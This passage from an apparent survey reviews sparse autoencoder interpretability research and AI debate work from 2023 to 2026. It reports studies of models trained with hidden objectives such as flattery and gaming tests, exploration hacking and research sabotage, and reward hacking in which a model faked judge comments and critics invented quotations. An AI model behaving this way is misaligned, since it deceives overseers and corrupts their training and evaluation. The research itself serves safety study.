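Two groups reported in autumn 2023 that SAEs worked on language models. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) used open models with 70 and 410 million parameters. To measure a feature's interpretability, they had a language model describe the feature from sample texts and then use the description to predict how active it would be on other texts. The feature's score was the correlation between its predicted and actual activity.

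On average, SAE features scored well above neurons, random directions and principal components in the early layers, but the advantage almost disappeared in the last layer. The scores were often modest. The first five features in one dictionary scored between −0.11 and 0.57.

Cunningham and colleagues also tested whether the features affected the model's output. They took sentences such as "Alice gave a snack to", where the model should supply a name from earlier in the text, and edited the activations to make it predict a different name. This took fewer edits with SAE features than with principal components.

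Bricken and colleagues studied a model with a single layer of 512 neurons. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion samples of its activations, and focused on the SAE with 4,096 features. One of its features responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training data but 81% of the text fragments on which the feature was active, and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. The neuron that matched it best responded to a mixture of languages. A second model, trained from a different random start, had a nearly identical feature, with a correlation of 0.91. This is good evidence that SAEs can find real features, though the team had picked ones that were easy to check.

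It was unclear whether the method would work on a large model. In May 2024, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized production model, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. They trained three SAEs on activations from the middle of the model, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on each token.

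The best-known feature, from the largest dictionary, activated on descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on pictures of it, although the SAE had been trained only on text. When the researchers fixed the feature at ten times its highest normal value, Claude described itself as the bridge.

A feature for errors in code is stronger evidence that the method found abstract concepts. It activated on a misspelt variable name in three programming languages and on division by zero, but not on the same misspelling in English prose. Raising the feature's activation made the model produce an error message for correct code, and lowering it made the model give the output that faulty code would have produced without the bug.

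Templeton and colleagues also compared random samples of features and neurons, and found that the features were more interpretable on average. Of the features they checked, 82% had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in the earlier layers, so the SAE had done more than rediscover neurons.

In June 2024, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI followed with *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, in which they trained a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4's activations for 40 billion tokens. Their SAE keeps only the k largest values in each code and sets the rest to zero. This controls sparsity directly, so researchers no longer have to tune λ. The team measured whether the SAE recovered features they expected to exist, whether simple explanations fitted the features' activity, and whether each feature affected only a few of the model's predictions.

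The interpretability team at Google DeepMind made scaling SAEs one of its two main goals for 2024, alongside basic research on how they work. The team suspected that the encoder was too simple. In one experiment, it kept a trained dictionary, discarded the encoder and computed the best code for each input separately. Dictionaries trained with more active entries were better, even when the team later allowed only a few entries per input. DeepMind then released Gemma Scope, an open collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models, so that outside researchers could study large dictionaries without paying to train them.

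### What proponents hoped for

The most ambitious hope was for what Cunningham and colleagues called "enumerative safety", a complete list of a model's features that would let people guarantee it would not deceive them. Bricken and colleagues wanted to monitor a network for particular features and change its behaviour predictably. In *Extracting concepts from GPT-4*, OpenAI more cautiously hoped that interpretability would eventually make models more trustworthy and easier to steer.

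Templeton and colleagues came closest to testing such hopes. They found features related to deception, power-seeking, flattery, security flaws and biological weapons. But they wrote that they had not shown any feature to be "actually" useful for safety, only that many seemed "plausibly" useful.

| Hope | Evidence in the Claude 3 Sonnet paper |
|---|---|
| Change a model's behaviour predictably | Worked in many chosen examples, without a rigorous comparison with other steering methods |
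| Know reliably whether a model is lying | One case study of an untrue answer |
| Detect and stop help with biological weapons | A feature for the topic, but no test of detection |
| Tell whether a model that seems safe in training will be safe in use | Features learned from text also worked on images; no test of safety |

In the deception case study, the researchers asked Claude to forget a word, which it can't do, though it normally claims that it has. Just before the answer, a feature for internal conflict was active. When they raised this feature's activation to twice its maximum, Claude repeated the word and said that it could not forget it. Raising a feature for honesty had a similar effect.

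This shows that a person can find and use a relevant feature without knowing in advance what to look for. It provides little evidence about how well the feature detects lies. Measuring that would have required counting, across many true and false answers, how often the feature missed a lie or was active on an honest answer. An internal conflict feature would presumably also be active when a model honestly discusses a dilemma.

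The paper included a small comparison with simpler methods. For a few concepts, the researchers subtracted the activations on negative examples from those on positive examples, using the same few texts that had led them to the SAE feature. They could not interpret the resulting directions, most of which failed to steer the model as expected. They did not conclude that probes were worse in general, because people normally train probes on far more examples, as researchers did in later tests on practical tasks.

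Sharkey, Batson and colleagues reviewed the field in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* in January 2025. The group, which included researchers from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, concluded that the field "still has considerable distance to cover" before it meets most of its scientific and engineering goals.

### Problems already visible in 2024

SAE reconstructions left out much of what was in the models' activations. Anthropic's SAEs left up to 35% of the variance in Claude's activations unexplained. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4's activations with an SAE's reconstruction, the model performed like one trained with roughly a tenth of GPT-4's computing power. A monitor that reads only the SAE's features would miss whatever the reconstruction omits.

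The dictionaries were also incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of them. About 65% of that dictionary's entries were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million text fragments. Templeton and colleagues found that a concept was likely to have its own feature only if its frequency in the training data was at least about one over the number of live entries. By this rule, a concept that appears once in a billion fragments needs about a billion live entries. They thought that finding all the features in every layer with existing methods would take much more computing power than training the model had. This was a problem for enumerative safety, since a dangerous concept may well be rare.

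Feature splitting makes it hard to say what the correct list of features would be. Anthropic's smallest dictionary had one feature for San Francisco, the next had two, and the largest had eleven, each for something more specific. If the features are the model's real units, their number should not depend on the dictionary size a researcher chose. Splitting also matters in practice, because someone who monitors one feature for dishonesty may need to monitor several. Templeton and colleagues warned that some of their findings might change if the SAE had grouped ideas about dishonesty differently, though they had seen no evidence of this.

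The sparsity term can also cause feature absorption, in which the entry for a specific concept also represents part of a more general one, and the general entry stops activating in those cases. Suppose a dictionary has one entry for deception and another for tax fraud, and a text about tax fraud contains both concepts at strength 1, in directions at right angles. If each entry represents only its own concept, the activations add up to 2. If the tax fraud entry tilts to point midway between the two directions, it can represent both concepts by itself with an activation of √2, or about 1.41. Reconstruction is just as good and the penalty is lower, so training favours a deception entry that doesn't activate on tax fraud. A researcher who checks the deception entry by reading the texts that activate it will find deception in all of them and won't notice that tax fraud is missing.

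Bricken and colleagues had seen gaps of this kind in 2023. Their Arabic feature was inactive on several instances of the prefix "al-" where another feature specific to Arabic was active. They could find the gap because a computer can check which characters belong to the Arabic script, but no similar check exists for deception.

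## Sparse autoencoders tested against simple baselines, 2024 to 2026

At the end of 2024 it was unclear how much the known flaws of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) mattered in practice. An SAE that missed some of a model's features could still be the best tool for catching harmful requests or changing the model's behaviour. Several groups compared SAEs with simpler methods on such tasks, and the simpler methods usually did better.

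### Harmful requests and unseen jailbreaks

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues described an attempt by Google DeepMind's interpretability team to find a practical use for its SAEs. They reasoned that SAEs should already make some practical task easier if they were ever going to help with ambitious goals such as detecting deception.

The team chose to detect prompts in which the user wants help with something harmful. In practice, such a detector will have to handle jailbreaks that its developers have never seen, and the team expected SAEs to have an advantage there. A linear probe can rely on any accidental difference between the harmful and harmless examples in its training data. A probe restricted to a few meaningful SAE features should have fewer of these differences to rely on.

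The 4,046 training prompts combined harmful requests from one public collection with harmless ones from another. The team added four jailbreaks, including role-play scripts, to harmful prompts. It also made harmless prompts that looked harmful, for instance by asking how many words a dangerous request contained. The 3,850 test prompts came from different collections, with two new jailbreaks and two new ways of making harmless prompts look harmful, such as asking the model to repeat a text in capitals. Every detector used the activations of Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google.

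The team scored each detector by the chance that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the test prompts. The best single SAE feature could not fit even the training data. Probes on 5 to 20 features did almost perfectly on new prompts similar to the training data but scored lower than the linear probe on the new jailbreaks, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

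DeepMind had trained these SAEs on ordinary text rather than conversations with the chat model, which could explain part of the gap. Further training on conversations closed only about half of it. The team also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations and found that it had lost information needed to detect unfamiliar jailbreaks. On familiar prompts, these probes scored only about 0.002 lower than probes on the activations themselves, but on new prompts they scored 0.048 lower with the original SAE and 0.039 lower with the retrained one.

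SAEs did help the team find a flaw in its data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, because the harmless prompts included questions while the harmful ones were all instructions. The team removed such differences before the final comparison. If it hadn't, the linear probe would presumably have learned them and done worse on new prompts, so the published scores understate what the SAE contributed.

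### 113 datasets

A single task may happen to suit one method, so Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline made the front page or whether a place is in Manhattan. For each task, they trained a probe on the 16 or 128 SAE features whose average activity differed most between the two classes. They compared these probes with five standard classifiers trained on the raw activations.

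They tested whether someone who already had the five classifiers would gain anything from SAE probes. For each task, they picked the method that did best on a validation set and scored it on separate test data, first without SAE probes among the options and then with them. This avoids the common mistake of trying many SAEs and reporting whichever does best on the test data.

| Condition | What changed | Result with SAE probes |
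|---|---|---|
| Standard | Up to 1,024 balanced examples | Chosen for 14 of 113 tasks, with a slight overall loss |
| Scarce data | As few as 2 examples | No average gain |
| Imbalance | 5% to 95% of examples positive | No average gain |
| Wrong labels | Up to half the labels flipped | No average gain over logistic regression |
| Shifted data | Eight tasks with, for example, another language or altered names | Often worse than logistic regression |

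The researchers had expected SAEs to do better in the last four conditions, where a good set of concepts should make up for poor data. They found a partial explanation for why SAEs didn't do better on shifted data. A probe for the phrase "living room" used eight features, including one for objects and materials in scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant feature improved the score on shifted data by 0.024.

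SAE features revealed mislabelled examples and accidental patterns in several datasets, as they had at DeepMind. But Kantamneni and colleagues could find similar problems with an ordinary probe, by looking at the texts it scored highest. They also re-examined one of the few positive results, in which Anthropic researchers had found that SAEs gave a slight advantage in detecting misuse of biology if the probe used each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt. SAEs no longer had a consistent advantage when the comparison included ordinary probes that learn which parts of a prompt to weigh most.

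### Steering

Anthropic's model that described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge had made steering the best-known use of SAEs. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with other ways of making a model bring up a given concept. The concepts came from the published labels of SAE features in two Gemma models, 500 for each of the four layers tested. Most of the other methods learned each concept from 144 examples, half with the concept and half without.

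A language model gave each steered answer three grades from 0 to 2, for including the concept, addressing the user's request and being fluent. The final score was the harmonic mean of the three grades. An answer graded 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5, and an answer with a 0 for fluency gets 0 regardless of its other grades.

Asking the model to include the concept worked best, followed by fine-tuning. SAEs did worse than difference-in-means, both at getting the model to include a concept and at detecting whether a text contained one. Difference-in-means subtracts the average activations on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. The SAE results are poor given that the list of concepts came from the SAEs' own labels, though an inaccurate label would also make a good feature look bad.

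Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) pursued the second possibility in *Steering LLMs?* by using labelled data to choose and name the features. SAEs then came close to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains few parameters, on the same benchmark. Jørgensen and Hansen call this a partial rebuttal. The result suggests that Wu and colleagues had often steered with the wrong feature when the SAE contained better ones. But anyone with labelled data for a concept can also use difference-in-means, without training an SAE.

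The simpler method also did better on a later benchmark for controlling which language a model answers in. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a critical survey of 138 studies, reports that difference-in-means scored 84.5 on raw activations and 42.3 on SAE features. It adds that the two versions acted on different layers, so the gap may not be entirely due to the SAE.

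### What DeepMind decided

In the same post of March 2025, Smith and colleagues at DeepMind announced that they would give basic research on SAEs lower priority. They called their own results disheartening but not sufficient reason for the change. They also cited the probing and steering studies and a third study, in which suppressing SAE features worked worse than existing methods for removing a model's knowledge of bioweapons. The successes of SAEs seemed mostly niche to them. In one, SAEs were the best way to stop a model from writing regular expressions, a notation for text patterns that is probably easy to isolate with an SAE.

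The DeepMind team's argument rested more on the shortage of good results than on any one bad result. If SAEs were a large advance, the team thought, it should not be so hard to find realistic tasks on which they beat a baseline. This reasoning is reasonable, but the studies behind it were less independent than they look. Nanda and Rajamanoharan co-wrote both the DeepMind post and the probing study, and their colleague Arthur Conmy co-wrote the bioweapons study. Only the steering study came from a separate group. However, the DeepMind researchers had spent years building SAEs and had good reason to hope for a better result.

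They thought SAEs were unlikely to transform interpretability and guessed that the field had invested too much in them. But they did not say that SAEs were useless or that others should stop working on them, nor did they promise to abandon SAEs themselves, and they still recommended them for investigating puzzling behaviour in a model. They also admitted that it is very hard to tell a fundamental flaw from one that somebody will fix, and mentioned Matryoshka SAEs, a modified version that had reduced feature absorption.

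The decision was part of a change in the team's goals for interpretability. The team had partly aimed to recover the true set of concepts inside a model, but Smith and colleagues now doubted that such a set exists. They argued that an imperfect picture would be enough if it helped to show, for example, whether a model was only pretending to be aligned. On this view, a slightly worse SAE might be worth using if it needed fewer resources. The team turned to comparing models before and after training, studying models that researchers had deliberately made deceptive, and interpreting models that reason at length. It later set out its approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

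### Whether probing was a fair test

Sam Marks, of Anthropic, argued that DeepMind's experiment tested whether classifiers work better when they depend on few concepts, rather than whether SAEs do their job. In his view, even if an SAE decomposed a model's activations perfectly into concepts that people understand, a probe on a few of those concepts might generalise no better than a probe on the full activations.

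The DeepMind researchers partly agreed with Marks, writing that they had become much less sure that even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on new jailbreaks. But one of them replied that people need to detect harmful intent, and that a clear performance gap suggests the SAE had not found the right concepts. Marks is right that the experiment provides little evidence about whether SAE features match the model's own concepts, but it is still good evidence against using SAEs as detectors when a linear probe is available.

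Marks also disagreed about where interpretability is most useful. He put only about 35% of its expected value in discovering problems nobody had anticipated. He thought most of the rest lay in cases where people know what they are worried about but cannot collect data that isolates it. One of his examples was the problem behind ELK.

Marks's group had a small demonstration. A classifier that guessed people's professions from their biographies had learned to rely on gender, and the group used SAE features to remove that reliance without any data that separated gender from profession. Someone then found that deleting gendered words from the biographies also worked well. Marks accepted that the task had been easier than he thought, but not that this refuted the general argument. Another participant doubted that the situation would arise much in practice, because the effort spent on interpretability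 could go into creating the missing data.

### SAEs with random parts

Whether an SAE finds a model's real concepts is hard to test because nobody has a list of them. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) instead made artificial activations from known directions. Each activation was 100 numbers long and combined about 20 out of 3,200 random directions. They gave each of four types of SAE a dictionary of exactly 3,200 entries and set it to use 20 at a time, although nobody knows the correct values for a real model. They then counted how many of the true directions had a close match in each dictionary.

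| Type of SAE | All features equally common | Some features much rarer than others |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 3 of 3,200 | 7–9% |
| JumpReLU and Matryoshka | almost none | 7–9% |

In the more realistic case, with rare features, almost all the features that the four types of autoencoder found were among the most common. This supports the earlier worry that a dictionary will miss rare and dangerous concepts. All four types still accounted for about 71% of the variance in the activations, which researchers might take for success.

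The percentages may not carry over to language models. Korznikov and colleagues expected real activations to be harder for sparse autoencoders, because real concepts occur together in complicated ways. But their artificial space was also unusually crowded, with only 100 dimensions. Two random directions typically overlap by about 0.1 in that space and by about 0.02 in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, so features interfere with each other less in the real model.

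In their second experiment, they trained ordinary SAEs on real activations from Gemma and Llama models, alongside constrained SAEs whose directions had to stay near their random starting values. The constraint hardly affected the usual scores. For one type of SAE, a language model given written descriptions of the features predicted when they would be active with an accuracy of 0.88 for the constrained version and 0.90 for the ordinary one. On a test of editing facts, the constrained version scored 0.73 and the ordinary one 0.72.

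"Near" was a loose requirement, because each direction could turn by up to 37 degrees, which leaves plenty of room for learning. When the researchers fixed the directions, the editing score fell to about 0.6, and in another type of SAE the share of variance explained fell from 0.85 to 0.58. Training therefore improves on random directions. The experiment shows that a high score on the usual tests is weak evidence that an SAE has found real concepts. Korznikov and colleagues describe it as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

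### Unreliable scores

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examined SAEBench, the standard collection of such tests. Two of its measures test whether deleting a few features removes one concept from a classifier while leaving others intact. At some settings, SAEs scored worse on both measures the longer they trained. One measure was also so noisy that, at a common setting with an average score of 0.094, two SAEs' scores had to differ by 0.083 for a single run of each to tell them apart. Chanin recommends against using either measure.

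The best measure was a probing test based on the 113 datasets that Kantamneni and colleagues had collected, which could detect a difference of less than 0.01 between two SAEs. But when Chanin trained four variants of one design three times each, only 7 of 34 measures reliably distinguished the variants, and four of those were basic measures of reconstruction. On several of the others, a different variant scored best in each round of training. Researchers have usually justified new SAE designs by small gains on tests like these, so some of the reported progress may be due to chance.

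Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found another source of error and a way to reduce it. In many language models, a few activations are so large that a single direction accounts for almost all the variance. An SAE can then score extremely well by reconstructing that direction and little else. One SAE for Qwen 2.5 7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but only two-thirds of the variance outside the dominant direction.

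The dominant direction also made rankings of feature importance unreliable. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on GPT-2 from different random starts and listed the 50 features whose removal did the most damage to the model. On average, 47 of them had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features picked at random. Each SAE had reconstructed the dominant direction from a different set of features. When the researchers removed that direction before training and put it back afterwards, between 73% and 99.5% of the top 50 features recurred in the affected models. Even then, only 44% to 68% of features recurred across whole dictionaries.

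This flaw probably doesn't explain the earlier failures. DeepMind's detection experiment, the main probing results and AxBench all used Gemma 2 models, in which 87% to 92% of the top features recurred without any correction.

### Looking for hidden behaviour

The strongest case for SAEs is that they can show an investigator something nobody had thought to label. Anthropic tried this in its 2025 auditing game, in which four teams searched for a hidden objective that the company had trained into a model. Three teams found it, and SAEs helped. But Marks, who worked on the game, later said that semantic search had proved a good baseline. This method searches the model's training data for passages by meaning and needs no access to activations. He concluded that training data was easier to understand without interpretability than he had realised.

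A game with four teams cannot measure how much each tool contributes, and nobody can play it again once they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore used an AI agent as the investigator. They trained each of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and not to confess to it. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right.

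The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs using only ordinary chat. The most useful additional tool, which raised the success rate to 58.0%, had a second model write many varied openings for the target to continue as plain text, outside the chat format. Two other tools that generated many prompts reached 53.2% and 51.6%. None of these three tools reads activations. Of the tools that do, SAEs and one other gave little benefit on any kind of target, and steering the target towards honesty reduced the success rate to 22.3%, partly because steered models admitted to faults they did not have.

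SAEs clearly helped with one kind of model, which was sceptical of AI regulation. The agent discovered this scepticism in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with SAEs, after seeing active features for AI governance and criticism of government. It did better on the same model with other tools, succeeding in 14 runs with activation oracles (language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations) and in 15 with each of two of the prompting tools.

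Some of the failures were due to the agent. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that gave the expected answers to the tests. The SAE showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. A better investigator might have used this strong hint. Sheshadri and colleagues also used an existing SAE for Llama and showed the agent only the SAE's features on 50 general prompts. They expect that more work on the tools would improve the results.

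AuditBench is still the most direct comparison for the job that SAEs are supposed to suit best, and its result is discouraging. It may even overstate how well tools that read activations work, because training a model on one narrow behaviour tends to leave a small, readable change in its activations, while a fault that developed gradually during ordinary training might not.

### The state of the evidence in late 2026

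Research on SAEs has continued, and most of the 138 studies that Lamsiyah and colleagues reviewed date from 2025 and 2026. The studies include both successes and failures, and the survey attributes much of the disagreement to differences in what researchers compared. Some positive classification results came from comparing an SAE with a probe that reads only the last token of a text, and the SAE's advantage shrinks against a better baseline. Other gains depend heavily on the setting. In one sentiment-recognition experiment, an SAE-based method improved the score by 37 points with one wording of the prompt and by 3 with another.

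Lamsiyah and colleagues also distinguish whether a feature is useful from whether it correctly explains the model's behavior. Even a successful edit does not prove that the model normally uses a feature, because changing the activations can make the model reach the answer in a way it normally would not. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge demonstration showed that the feature could control the model, but not what part it plays in ordinary answers.

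The survey recommends starting with a well-tuned linear probe when the detection target is known. To control a model's output, it recommends trying simple directions in the activations before using an SAE. It considers SAEs more attractive when one dictionary can serve many questions, or when the aim is discovery. These uses are much more limited than the hope in 2023, which was a complete list of a model's concepts. Marks had never expected such a list, but he too thought that people who had counted on one should now change their minds considerably.

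Researchers have yet to separate the value of the dictionary from that of the method for choosing features. Jørgensen and Hansen improved steering considerably by choosing features differently. Lamsiyah and colleagues propose to pair each of several dictionaries with the same selection methods, and to give competing methods the same labels and amount of tuning. They would then compare how well each combination works and how much it damages the model's other abilities.

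## Debate between language models, 2023 to 2026

By 2023, language models could write the kind of arguments that OpenAI's researchers had acted out among themselves in 2019. Researchers could therefore run thousands of debates without recruiting human debaters and start training models on the results.

### Hidden passages

In most of the early studies, the debaters had information that the judge lacked. Julian Michael and colleagues ran a study in 2023 in which two human debaters read a story and argued over a question about it, while the judge saw only their arguments and the passages they quoted. Akbir Khan and colleagues used this setup with language models in 2024. In both studies, debate could lead to more accurate judgments than consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer.

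Hiding the story from the judge may exaggerate the benefit of debate. A judge who can't read the story gains from anyone who quotes the relevant part, and having an opponent makes it more likely that someone will. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, point out that the advantage shrinks when the judge can see the passage, which suggests that some of the gain came from finding evidence rather than from checking arguments better. The comparison with consultancy can also be unfair. If the experimenter assigns the adviser a wrong answer half the time, the judge hears only the argument for the wrong answer in those sessions, which makes debate look better by comparison.

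In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested debate on mathematics, code and logic problems that the judge could read in full, and found weak effects or none. The same year, Samuel Arnesen and colleagues trained models to win debates by playing against themselves. Their judges became more accurate, but the debates were again about stories the judges couldn't read. The main question for the later work was whether debate helps a judge who can see everything but isn't capable enough to evaluate it.

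### Answering the obfuscated argument

Theorists meanwhile worked on obfuscated arguments, which had been the main reason for pessimism in 2020. In 2023, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed doubly-efficient debate, which lets an honest debater with realistic computing power win even against an opponent with exponentially more. But debaters have to write out their whole argument in a form that a person could check. For a large change to a computer program, they would have to document how and why every piece of the code works. Ordinary debate avoids this by following a single disputed point.

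*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the opponent's task. In older protocols, one debater breaks a claim into subclaims and the opponent has to pick out the false one. The new protocol only requires the opponent to estimate how likely each subclaim is to be true.

1. The prover, Alice, answers a yes-or-no question. The estimator, Bob, gives a probability that the answer is yes, and Alice earns a small reward if a random draw from his probability matches her answer.
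2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then breaks the question into a few subclaims that would settle it.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on each other.
4. A random draw from Bob's probabilities makes each subclaim true or false, and these answers imply a yes or no to the question above them.
5. Alice receives s × (v − p), and Bob loses the same amount. Here p is Bob's earlier probability, v is 1 if the implied answer is yes and 0 if it is no, and s is 1 if Alice said "too low", −1 if she said "too high" and 0 otherwise.
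6. Alice picks one subclaim, and they repeat the process on it with larger rewards. In the last round, a human judgement takes the place of the random draw.

The factoring trick no longer works under these rules. Suppose Alice again denies that a huge number has factors, saying of each of ten ranges that the smaller factor isn't there. Bob can respond without finding the false statement, by giving each of the ten a 90% chance of being true and adding that exactly one is false. This agrees with his view that her overall claim is false, so she gains nothing from the comparison. If she picks a range and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten, which averages to zero. Saying "too high" also averages to zero. She can expect to gain only if she knows something about the ranges that Bob's numbers leave out.

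Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any given Alice, there is a Bob who can find such probabilities with a bounded amount of extra computation. Each additional subclaim in a round multiplies that bound by about eight, so Alice can use only a few subclaims per round.

Bob can use the same doubt against a correct argument. The protocol therefore needs a stability assumption, under which small errors in the probabilities of the subclaims don't change the conclusion much. If each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion can be wrong with probability at most ρ × ε, so a low ρ means a stable argument. Suppose 20 of 30 studies find that a drug works. An opponent would have to cast 25% doubt on each of the 20 to remove the majority, so ρ is 4. In a proof with ten steps that all have to hold, 10% doubt about each step is enough to undermine the conclusion, so ρ is 10.

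An honest Alice can earn at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, where d is the number of levels in the argument. With three levels, that is 1/256 for the drug studies and 1/10,000 for the ten-step proof, so the reward for honesty quickly becomes too small to notice. If Alice can find only unstable arguments, the protocol rejects them even when they are correct. Rejecting a correct argument is safer than accepting a wrong one, but it could exclude much of mathematics and engineering, where one wrong step often invalidates the whole result.

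An earlier preprint defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong, and three of the paper's six authors found and fixed the error. The theorem also assumes that Alice knows the answer to every subclaim in her honest argument and that the person judging the last subclaim judges it correctly. None of the 2026 experiments described below used this protocol.

### The safety-case sketch

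The UK AI Security Institute, a government body where Irving then worked, set out what else debate would need. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. The system is an imaginary AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage the research by reporting false results. The agent works for about 12 hours in a data centre with no outside connection and sends back something like a research paper. The company then resets the data centre.

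| What the developer must show | What was missing in 2025 |
|---|---|
| The agent has learned to play the debate game well | A way to show that it isn't avoiding strong moves to stop training from reinforcing them |
| Playing well means answering honestly, with few exceptions | A proof for the protocol, evidence of stability, and human judges without systematic biases |
| The agent stays honest while in use | Correctly configured training throughout its use |
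| A few errors can't cause a disaster | Assurance that the agent can't save its errors for a coordinated attack |

Avoiding strong moves in this way is called exploration hacking. Buhl and colleagues did not know how to rule it out and called it a major gap. They thought it was the main obstacle to good play, but called this belief "mostly a hunch". They left the space for evidence blank, both for this belief and for stability. Prover-estimator debate also has no cross-examination, so a debater could again exploit an ambiguous word, as in the iceberg debate.

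The safety case sketch concluded that nobody could yet make a strong case this way, but it is still useful because it identifies the missing results precisely enough for someone to work on them. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) is more critical of AI safety cases in general, arguing that researchers have borrowed the method from industries such as aviation without its main purpose, which is to reduce hazards throughout a system's life. This criticism applies only partly to the sketch, which is mostly about how to train the agent and how to keep training it while it is in use.

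### When a critic helps a weak judge

In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues tested debate without hidden information and without requiring any model to argue against its own assessment. A strong model, the proposer, wrote a program or solved a visual logic puzzle. A second copy of the same model, the critic, said whether it agreed and why, and a weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer defended its solution without a critic.

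The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which averages a judge's performance on correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge who approves everything scores badly. They also read sampled transcripts to see how often judges who reached the right verdict had checked the solution themselves.

| Debater and judge | Task | Change in score with a critic | Judges who checked, without and with a critic |
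|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | code | +14.0 points | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | logic | +14.0 | 88%, 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | logic | +15.7 | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | code | +1.4 (not significant) | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | code | −0.2 (not significant) | 67%, 53% |

Debate helped in the three pairings where the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge kept checking for itself. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and judges summarised its objection without checking it. Most of the benefit came from judges approving fewer wrong solutions. For training, this is more useful than approving more correct solutions, because rewarding a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat it.

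Judges who saw only the solution and the critic's opening speech did as well as those who read a full exchange. On this evidence, a developer who needs a verdict could stop at one critique, and the back-and-forth that Irving and colleagues relied on in 2018 adds nothing. The back-and-forth may still matter in training, which Elasky and colleagues did not study. Their explanation also rests on five pairings, and the first gain in the table fell to 7.3 points when the judge had a simpler prompt.

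### Training with debate

Better verdicts are useful for training only if they stay accurate when a model can earn reward by fooling the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues tested this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026). RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model replaces the human rater. They trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems by itself. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

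When trained with the judge alone, the model soon learned to cheat by inserting comments made to look like the judge's own. These appeared in about 90% of its answers when training was 30% complete. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500, and rewards kept rising while accuracy fell.

In the debate version, the same model also learned to act as a critic, and the critic's reward was the share of the judge's votes that the solution lost. The judge stayed reliable for much longer in this version.

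| Training signal | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the correct answers, a gain of only two percentage points. Accuracy also stayed near its peak, which is more important because on tasks where nobody can check the answers, a developer can't see when a model has started to cheat and so doesn't know when to stop training.

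Training did not make the critics honest. They were instructed to confirm correct solutions, but they learned to attack nearly every solution because attacks earned more reward. In early runs without a word limit, they beat almost every solution by writing long critiques, which impressed the judge. Kenton and colleagues think debate training produces critics that fool the judge by default, and they prevented this by limiting critiques to between 50 and 150 words. This limit may also keep an honest critic from making a complicated point.

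When the researchers weakened the judge by taking away its reasoning, critics invented quotations from the solutions they were attacking. Letting the solver reply then raised accuracy to near what the stronger judge had achieved without a reply. Rebuttals can therefore be useful during training, at least with a weak enough judge, though both sides also learned to write in capitals and make accusations.

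In a separate test, the researchers rewarded a critic for persuading the judge of the correct verdict. This critic improved slowly, while one rewarded only for classifying solutions learned to do so accurately. The result casts some doubt on the claim that refuting a lie is easier than telling one. In another 2026 study, Wells and colleagues also trained debaters on mathematics. Their solver became more accurate, but their critic learned to exploit the judge with false objections. Kenton and colleagues note that the problems in that study were easier and that the model could solve most of them before training.

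### People and AI systems as judges

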